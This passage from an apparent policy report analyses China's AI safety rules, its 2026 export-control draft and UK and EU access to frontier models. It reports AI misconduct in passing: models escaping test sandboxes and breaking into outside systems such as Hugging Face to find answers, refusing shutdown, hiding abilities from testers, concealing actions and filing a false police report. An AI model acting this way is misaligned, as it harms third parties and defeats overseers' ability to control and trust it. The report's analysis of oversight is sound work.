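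The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with the ministries of industry and information technology, science and technology, public security, and education, along with the National Development and Reform Commission and the broadcasting regulator. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

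Any service that could sway public opinion, which in practice means almost every chatbot, needs a security assessment. The company does most of the testing itself, using requirements that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. These became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

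The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Without the last rule, a model could pass by refusing everything.

These pass marks make sense for prohibited content but not for the most dangerous abilities. In a test of 1,000 questions, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. A regulator can tolerate some offensive jokes, but a single correct answer about how to make a pathogen more infectious could cause a disaster. The questions also test what the model will say, not what it can do. If the company publishes the weights, other people can train the model to stop refusing.

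In the 2024 document, the committee advised companies to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it did not set a test or a pass mark for any of them.

The company then sends its assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial cyberspace office. Officials there run their own checks and pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services it registers. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A firm that builds an app on a registered model goes through a lighter local procedure.

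After the launch, the company has to label AI-generated content, stop illegal output and report it to the authorities. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and they can suspend the service.

Most of this process therefore tests for prohibited content. The ethics review may consider autonomy, but none of the published steps requires anyone to measure whether the model can break into a network or escape from a test. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the limits of a British AISI testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Unlike some American models, it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. A question-and-answer test would not have revealed this ability, because the model needed tools and a restricted environment to escape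 from.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The dangers missing from the registration tests appear in another official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The same standards committee writes it under the CAC's guidance and has published a new version every September since 2024.

Version 1.0 already included loss of control. It said one could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for power. Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

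The committee, known as TC260, released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives agents and robots their own risk categories for the first time. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test and into real systems. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control. AISI's directors raised much the same concern with Burnham two months later.

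Version 3.0 grades a risk by how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. These criteria are closer to what matters than the EU's computing threshold, but someone has to judge each case. There are five grades, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary that compares the rules for agents to personnel management. Under these rules, an organisation gives each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, has a person approve risky actions, and cancels an agent's credentials when retiring it.

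In addition to dangerous models, the framework covers threats to ideology, damage to cultural diversity, and other countries' export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips. Such a broad list makes officials less likely to overlook a risk, but it makes it harder to tell which risks they would deal with first.

None of this is binding. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can still judge companies against the framework. The committee and the ministries can also make its ideas binding later by turning them into national standards and industry rules. This may already be happening with agents. The May 2026 policy directs developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions with the user. Outlook India reports that officials are also drafting a mandatory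 national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI believes would be the first in the world.

Testing is further behind. Version 3.0 is supposed to combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He also wanted better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and privacy. Wang was unusually frank for an official speaking three days after a major launch, and his account is consistent with the published rules.

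### A second benchmark, and an association for foreign meetings

MIIT has started developing its own tests. In July 2026, a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. Its benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will include attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

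The benchmark will test for 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the registration requirements, so MIIT's centre is probably using the same list. If so, companies could prepare for both at once, but the test platform that a second ministry is building would cover mostly the same content risks, while there is still no published pass mark for biological and cyber weapons.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is poorly equipped to fill this gap. It started in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under MIIT. Its members represent China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Unlike AISI, it is not a government testing body with a large staff of its own. It also has no role in registration and cannot require developers to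 hand over models.

Some of its members can test for frontier risks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of how far leading models could help with biological and cyber attacks, deceive people or copy themselves. But a company can register a chatbot without involving any of these members.

### The export-control draft of October 2026

MOFCOM and MOST have come closest to legally defining a frontier model in China, though only for exports. On 16 October 2026 they proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

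A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, such as its weights or source code, if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten.

The first figure in China's draft is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by 20 October. That is above the EU's threshold but only a fifth of the draft's figure.

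The parameter test matters more for now, because four Chinese models had already passed two trillion. Many Chinese developers save on computation by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. If a two-trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters at a time, the rule of thumb for training compute gives the amount of training data it would need to reach the first threshold:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens

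That is about 330 trillion tokens, 22 times as many as in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model. The two-trillion-parameter test would cover this model however little data it was trained on. The test is also easy to avoid, since a company can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. Read literally, the test could require a licence for a small, harmless model because it was among the ten safest in the world. The draft also does not name an official ranking.

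The list of banned exports is closer to the concerns of AISI and the AI Office. It includes AI that writes malicious code, rewrites it to avoid detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says these abilities include escaping from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and self-replication. The draft would also ban exports of high-performance agents for sensitive government and military uses, and of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law. The export bans would not stop a company from using the same technology inside China, although other laws, such as those on hacking, would still apply.

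The exceptions are large. In answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), MOFCOM said that technology already in the public domain would not need a licence, and that a company making restricted AI technology open source would get one automatically. Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an app or API without a licence. An attacker abroad could therefore still use many of the models on the restricted list.

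The licensing rules therefore look more like a way to protect and track valuable technology than a way to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk also classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. Colville thinks the priority is monitoring, but points out that the two ministries could later use the licences to delay or block a release. MOFCOM's safety explanation is much more convincing for the bans on malicious code and self-replication.

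### A draft that already affects developers

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have finalised the draft as of early December 2026. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, still describes the draft as a proposal. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the final scope was undecided.

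The previous revision took 194 days from draft to adoption. MOFCOM published the draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and adopted it with MOST on 15 July, the date on MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). At the same pace, the new list would take effect in late April 2027, but this estimate is rough because it relies on one earlier case and AI is a more contentious subject than battery materials.

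One part of the announcement already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The rule also covers exports they had already begun. A foreign takeover of a company that owns such technology also counts as an export, so a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus would now have to be registered. Companies judge for themselves whether the rule covers them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned in November that which activities they had to register was still unsettled.

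So far registration has not held companies up for long. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that a state media account claimed on 22 October, within six days of the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then released or licensed their technology abroad. The government has an interest in advertising a smooth start, but the report names the companies, so a false claim could embarrass the government.

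In November the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest Qwen model, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world.

It is hard to say how much of this the draft caused. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers cannot copy. In August, two months before the draft, Z.AI reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights. American companies had been restricting their strongest cyber models for months without any such rule. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler reason, that models are reaching the point where their cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, can do real harm. The draft probably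 strengthened a change that had already begun. Even so, few governments could expect their largest technology companies to move towards a proposal within a month.

### The case for sharing the work

Governing frontier AI takes several kinds of expertise that rarely exist in one organisation. In China, MOFCOM handles exports, the police deal with hackers, and institutes under MIIT know how factories use software. MOFCOM says it consulted research bodies, major companies and the ministries in charge of each industry before it published the October draft. A new AI agency would have to build this knowledge or borrow it, as AISI borrows from the NCSC.

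The CAC can also keep a chatbot off the market until it is satisfied, a power that the UK and the EU lack. It currently uses this power mainly to control content, which many people outside China would object to. But the standards committee could add tests for cyber attacks, pathogens and loss of control to the registration standard without a new law. China would mainly have to change what its officials test for, while the EU took years to create its powers over AI models.

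Defenders of the Chinese model can also argue that a shared system needs someone at the top to settle disputes, and that the Party fills this role. Some evidence suggests that the Party's priorities reach the ministries quickly. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. The same idea appears in the September framework and again in MOFCOM's explanation of the October draft, which includes a passage that matches the framework almost word for word. A standards committee and a trade ministry were at least working from the same instructions, although civil servants can copy a phrase without changing what they do.

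### Overlap, secrecy and the missing law

The same division of work creates overlap. MIIT published draft rules on AI ethics in August 2025, although MOST already had an ethics review system. Such duplication mostly wastes companies' time, but overlap is more dangerous when each body assumes that another has dealt with a risk.

The water utility case shows how this could happen in China. The CAC coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, the police supervise it, and the housing ministry oversees urban water supply. If a new chatbot could help a novice break into a water company's network, all three might reasonably assume that somebody had tested the chatbot for this ability before the CAC registered it. The published rules do not require such a test. The Party leadership could settle a dispute between the three, but it might not hear about the problem if each body thinks the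 risk is under control, because none would have a reason to raise a dispute.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how serious this is. The CAC publishes the names of services it has registered, but not their test results or the applications it has refused. The Party commissions meet in private. Officials may ask a developer about biological weapons during registration, or have the Ministry of State Security examine a model, without telling anyone else. Officials may therefore test for more than the published rules suggest. But Chinese researchers outside the process cannot find its mistakes in the way AISI's readers could when AISI disclosed the faulty router in Zero Energy.

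China also has no general AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, but its 2025 plan did not include one. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. For now, developers' duties come from separate rules on public services, data, research ethics and exports. This approach has let regulators respond quickly to chatbots and then agents without having to agree on one definition of AI.

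However, each set of rules applies only when a developer takes a specific action, such as launching a chatbot or sending technology abroad. If a company trained a very capable model and used it only internally to design the next one, it would not have to register the model with the CAC or apply to MOFCOM for a licence. Its own ethics committee might be the only body to review the project.

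## AI safety within China's national security system

The Chinese Communist Party leads national security work directly and defines national security broadly enough to include almost any danger from AI. It could therefore step in if a Chinese company trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house, even though the ministries' published rules might never apply. When Chinese officials class a danger as a national security matter, it moves closer to the top leadership, whereas the EU's AI Act does not apply when a member state uses an AI system purely for national security.

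### One field of security under the Party

In 2014, Xi Jinping introduced the comprehensive national security concept (also translated as the "holistic approach" or the "overall national security outlook"). It treats political, economic, technological and other security as one field under Party leadership, so even a bank failure or a food shortage can count as a national security matter. Most governments use "national security" mainly for defence, espionage and terrorism. The idea behind the broader scope is sensible, because officials who each watch one sector can miss a danger that crosses into another, as in the water utility case.

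China's national security doctrine ranks political security above the other kinds. The State Council Information Office's May 2025 white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"), has headings on putting political security first and on the Party's absolute leadership over national security work. Its section on what national security work supports begins with the Party's hold on power and the socialist system. Looking back on the doctrine's first ten years in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, counted the 2020 security law for Hong Kong among its main achievements.

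Xi also chairs the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates this work. On 30 May 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit, the commission met and called for better security governance of internet data and AI. It also stressed the need to safeguard political security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023).

The commission has no publicly known team that tests models. It could decide how much AI risk China should accept and have ministries enforce that decision, but it would need someone else to find out what a model can do.

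### The meaning of *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety from accidents and security against attackers. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the Chinese translation could stay the same. A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern a faulty model, a hacker, a political rumour or all three, and a translator often has to guess which.

The most important Chinese text on AI *anquan* comes from the Third Plenum of July 2024, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee that set the direction of reform for years ahead. The CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) has 60 numbered paragraphs. *Anquan* occurs seven times in paragraph 51 alone, and the official translators rendered it in several ways. Six of the seven phrases name a recognisable field:

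| Chinese phrase | Official English | Typical danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 公共安全 | public security | Disasters and other emergencies |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety | Industrial accidents |
| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety | Contaminated products |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity | Laboratory leaks and deliberate attacks |
| 网络安全 | cybersecurity | Attacks on networks |
| 人工智能安全 | safety of artificial intelligence | Not specified |

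The translators used two English words for the biological danger because one would have covered only accidents or only attacks. For AI they used only "safety", but the Chinese phrase also supports "security", and Bloomberg (2024) translated it as an "AI security supervision system".

### What the Third Plenum asked for

In paragraph 51, the Central Committee promised to ["institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence"](#). It did not define the danger or describe the systems.

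The word translated as "systems", *zhidu* (制度), usually means rules and arrangements rather than an organisation, so the Committee was not necessarily promising a new agency.

The promise on AI is in part XIII of the resolution, which deals with national security. The Jamestown Foundation points out that the equivalent document from 2013 had no such part. Within part XIII, the promise appears in paragraph 51, alongside workplace accidents, disaster relief and unsafe food, while paragraph 50 covers the national security system itself and paragraph 53 covers foreign threats. The resolution deals with generative AI separately, together with internet management. This suggests that the promise was at least partly about accidents and attacks, since the resolution covers online content elsewhere.

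The Central Committee did not tell a specific body to build the oversight systems. In paragraph 60 it ordered officials to "designate competent departments" for each reform and to define their responsibilities clearly. Officials may therefore have assigned the job in an internal document, but the leadership does not appear to have announced the choice.

The China Media Project (2024) thought AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, but found few specifics. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng called the resolution one of the strongest public signs that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety, but said its implementation remained to be seen.

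### Later texts and the missing name

The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. It was the first on the subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi called the risks "unprecedented" and asked for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk found this much more specific than earlier policy statements. It also noted a resemblance to documents the China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated in Paris, one of which proposed warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

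Xi still focused mainly on development, and wanted China to rely on its own technology and put AI to practical use. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* concluded that China hoped to compete with the United States by adopting AI widely rather than by racing to build human-level systems. The official account of the session did not name a body to run the warning system.

The white paper followed in May 2025. One of its headings covers keeping emerging fields safe and reliable, but no heading names a body responsible for AI. The only owner named in the headings is the Party, which is responsible for national security as a whole.

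An AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits "the state" to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not say which part of the state should do this. Elsewhere the law makes the CAC responsible for coordinating cybersecurity, which gives it the best legal claim to coordinate the AI work too, though that is weaker than a duty to test models for loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that in November 2025, shortly after the legislature passed the amendments, senior officials were calling for precise legal "red lines" on AI.

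In its October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Central Committee listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capacity, along with data, biology, space and the deep sea. It did not assign AI to a particular body. In November 2025, Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, said that China would continue to prioritise AI development during the plan (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

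High-level Chinese texts often set a direction and leave the division of work to later documents, so it means little if any one of them doesn't name a responsible body, but it is more significant that none had been named after two years of such texts.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal. He runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for foreign intelligence, counter-espionage and the secret police. He listed six risks, in an order that can be pieced together from Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, and Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*:

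1. Hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
2. AI could make cyber attacks faster, easier and more damaging.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies could use it to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users could leak data through foreign products.
4. Other countries could restrict China's access to technology and monopolise the industry.
5. AI could develop faster than the laws and ethical standards that govern its use in society.
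6. Algorithms could change how armies fight.

When discussing cyber risk, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in attackers' abilities. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own cyber operations. He had good reason to worry about Mythos, which had also alarmed European finance ministers. But a Chinese regulator cannot make an American model safer by refusing to register it, so this part of his warning is mainly an argument for stronger defences.

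Loss of control is not one of the six risks, but it is a core risk in version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which another part of the government published one day later.

The order in which Chen lists the risks deserves limited weight, because a health minister would probably have written a different list. The doctrine Chen has to apply puts political security first, and his ministry exists to catch spies and subversives. In an April 2026 article about threats to China in general, he also began with foreign-backed subversion and put the technology contest between great powers last, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). Still, The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* called Chen's AI article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

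China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen asked for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, AI-specific laws, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. It does not specify who would run the platform. His requests suggest that the oversight systems promised in 2024 had not been working well.

### The argument that AI has the highest possible owner

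Defenders of the Chinese arrangement can argue that national security status makes AI risk the responsibility of the people with the most power to act on it. Xi leads the Party and chairs its security commission. If he decided a model was too dangerous, he would not have to wait for a new law, as a British prime minister might, or give the developer ten working days to respond, as the European Commission normally must.

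Concern about AI extends beyond the security services. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, warned at Davos in January 2025 that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. According to AI Safety in China, he compared safety to a car's brakes, because nobody can confidently accelerate on a motorway without them.

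On 30 September 2026 the AI scientist Zeng Yi went further in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper for officials. Colville reports that Zeng opposed deploying superintelligent AI until scientists had confirmed that people could control it, and warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. One scientist's article is not Party policy, but the newspaper's editors chose to present his argument to officials.

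### The argument that the regime comes first

Critics can reply that a leader responsible for every kind of security will attend first to the kind he ranks highest. In China, that is the Party's hold on power. The registration tests for chatbots fit this explanation, since they set detailed pass marks for prohibited content but none for self-replication. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Party's focus on content risks as "unwavering", although it found that version 2.0 of the governance framework paid more attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

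Officials' incentives probably strengthen this bias. An ambitious official would check a model's political answers before checking whether it can copy itself to another server. If a chatbot insults the Party leadership, users can share a screenshot within minutes and the official who approved it may be in trouble the same day, whereas a model's ability to copy itself may go unnoticed for months.

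China also has no agency with the staff and the duty to test models for loss of control and respond when something goes wrong. AI Safety in China reports that a senior Chinese legal scholar has argued that the central government should have the authority to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks. The Party leadership could presumably order a pause already, but the proposal suggests that no government body has a clear legal power to do so. Zeng similarly wanted government, industry, universities and the public to know exactly what their roles were.

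The two arguments are compatible, since the Party leadership can own the decision about how much risk to accept while nobody below it owns the testing. On the public evidence, this is the most likely description of China as of December 2026. The gap is a serious weakness because the leadership cannot stop a dangerous model it does not know about.

### What would tell the two apart

The two arguments could be tested if a Chinese model answered every political question correctly but copied itself to another server during an internal trial. If officials delayed its release, they would be treating loss of control as a national security risk in its own right. If they registered it because it had passed the content tests, the critics would be right about what the system protects. Blocking a model for spreading rumours would not settle the question, since it would be expected under either argument.

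Chen's proposed supervision platform could also provide evidence through who ran it, whether the Ministry of State Security, the CAC or a technical institute, and even more through what it monitored. A platform that tracked fake accounts and foreign data collection would serve political security. To deal with loss of control, its staff would need access to unreleased models and to developers' reports of agents that ignored instructions.

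Outsiders might not see either kind of evidence. China requires companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Colville notes, so officials could stop a dangerous model without anyone abroad hearing about it. Published rules are easier to check. The final text of the planned mandatory standard for AI agents should show whether developers must test for loss of control and which body has to enforce the result.

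## Access by agreement or by law, judged by the events of 2026

Officials in London, Brussels and Beijing cannot own the risk from a model without seeing the model or learning what its developer knows it has done. The EU's AI Office can demand this information, the UK's AISI has to ask for it, and Chinese ministries can demand it from Chinese companies but not from American ones. A series of incidents at American developers tested all three arrangements between July and November 2026.

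### Asking and demanding

According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI "is very well respected by developers. That is why it has early access." Developers also benefit from the tests. Eastern Eye reports that AISI's findings help them strengthen their safety measures, so a company that refuses a test loses a free check by some of the few people able to do one.

In spring 2026 this approach worked much better than the European one. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In May, after four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the Commission still could not say whether it would get access to the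 model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The argument for legal powers is that developers have good reasons to show testers a model before launch, but fewer reasons to volunteer an account of their own mistakes. A regulator can ask about those mistakes, and can put the same questions to companies that would never have given it access voluntarily. But it may get only a written description of a model, whereas AISI's staff can use the model themselves.

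### The July incidents

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents in the test got out of their closed environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, apparently to look for the test answers, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part.

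Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, because a set-up mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic apparently had not known about the incidents before the review, so until then it could honestly have told any government that nothing had happened, whether that government relied on a good relationship or a legal demand.

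More cases came out over the following months. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police in July, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, also cited incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

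### Who heard, and from whom

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about the first incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A day earlier, Soares had quoted a European association of small technology firms complaining that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence". The Commission had been quiet in public even though it knew about the incidents.

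It is hard to say whether the law was responsible. Both companies already had a duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission would not gain the power to fine them for another two days. The approaching change still gave them an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the Commission.

The arrangement looked worse by the autumn. In November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that the companies had been sending reports, but that the Commission lacked the full picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that the companies did not always seem to know what their agents were doing.

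The British government does not seem to have said when OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the July incidents. But it had its own evidence from tests reported in August. According to Eastern Eye, AI systems in these tests tried to carry out cyber attacks, invented false identities and concealed what they had done, although nobody had told them to. AISI's staff had also contained agents that acted against real organisations during the institute's tests. British officials could therefore study this behaviour directly while the Commission was reading companies' accounts of it. But no one could have learned from AISI's tests which three organisations Claude had broken into.

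The companies' own government also had trouble getting timely reports. In October, a task force set up by Donald Trump ordered AI companies to report security incidents immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic had been slow to do so in some cases, according to Ars Technica, as relayed by Infobae. If American officials were getting reports late, British and European officials could hardly expect to learn of every incident on time.

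### Washington's request

AISI ran into a problem in September 2026 because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US government had tested them. The problem had little to do with AISI's relationship with developers. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

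The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a senior official as saying that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because anyone who holds a model that is very good at finding software flaws can use it to find flaws in American networks, and an ally's laboratory is one more place from which the model could leak.

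AISI had already gone without access to one model. In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had "made clear" when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had it. He did not say in the letter whether Anthropic had chosen this itself or was following the White House's request. He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost access to all new models.

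The US government reversed its position a little over two weeks after the first reports. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited talks with the US government and the developers, including some at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

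Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the White House's request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's later test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that access had returned. It is less clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Even Narayan did not claim the arrangement was secure. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

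The episode suggests that technical respect is not enough to secure voluntary access. Anthropic suspended access after a third party objected, although nobody had suggested that AISI's tests were poor or that Anthropic had stopped trusting AISI's staff. Because the company had promised access voluntarily, it could do this without breaking any British law. Ministers deserve credit for quickly winning access back through diplomacy, but a less friendly administration in Washington might not have given way.

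A legal power like the EU's would not necessarily have got AISI the model, though. The EU had that power by then, and ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1 either. The power gives the EU little control over a model that is not on its market. If Anthropic had been selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain, a legal duty would at least have forced it to choose between paying a British fine and going against a request from its own government, and it might well have paid the fine.

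### The Commission starts asking

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking some about safety and others about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them after release.

Published accounts disagree about when the AI Office sent the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) was already reporting them on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers, so he is likely to know when the letters arrived, and his date fits Borak's report. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post in which Virkkunen announced letters that the Office had already sent. Boursorama's *IA : après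 une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* places that post on the last weekend of August.

The accounts also differ on whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. EU officials distinguish a simple request from one that the Commission makes by formal decision. For AI systems such as chatbots, Mondaq explains, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Office can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, which were the subject of these letters, the Act also allows a fine for ignoring a request. Both accounts can therefore be right, since the August letters were simple requests that a model provider could be fined for ignoring.

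A model provider can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum that appears in some reports, including the Reuters account in The Indian Express, applies instead to banned practices such as social scoring.

For several weeks the Commission did not say who had received the requests. On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese companies had also received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe*. She repeated at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These subjects closely match those of the August letters, so she was probably describing the same requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an EU investigation of the two companies, but a request for information comes before a formal investigation.

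Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied by early November and that the Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, specifically about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

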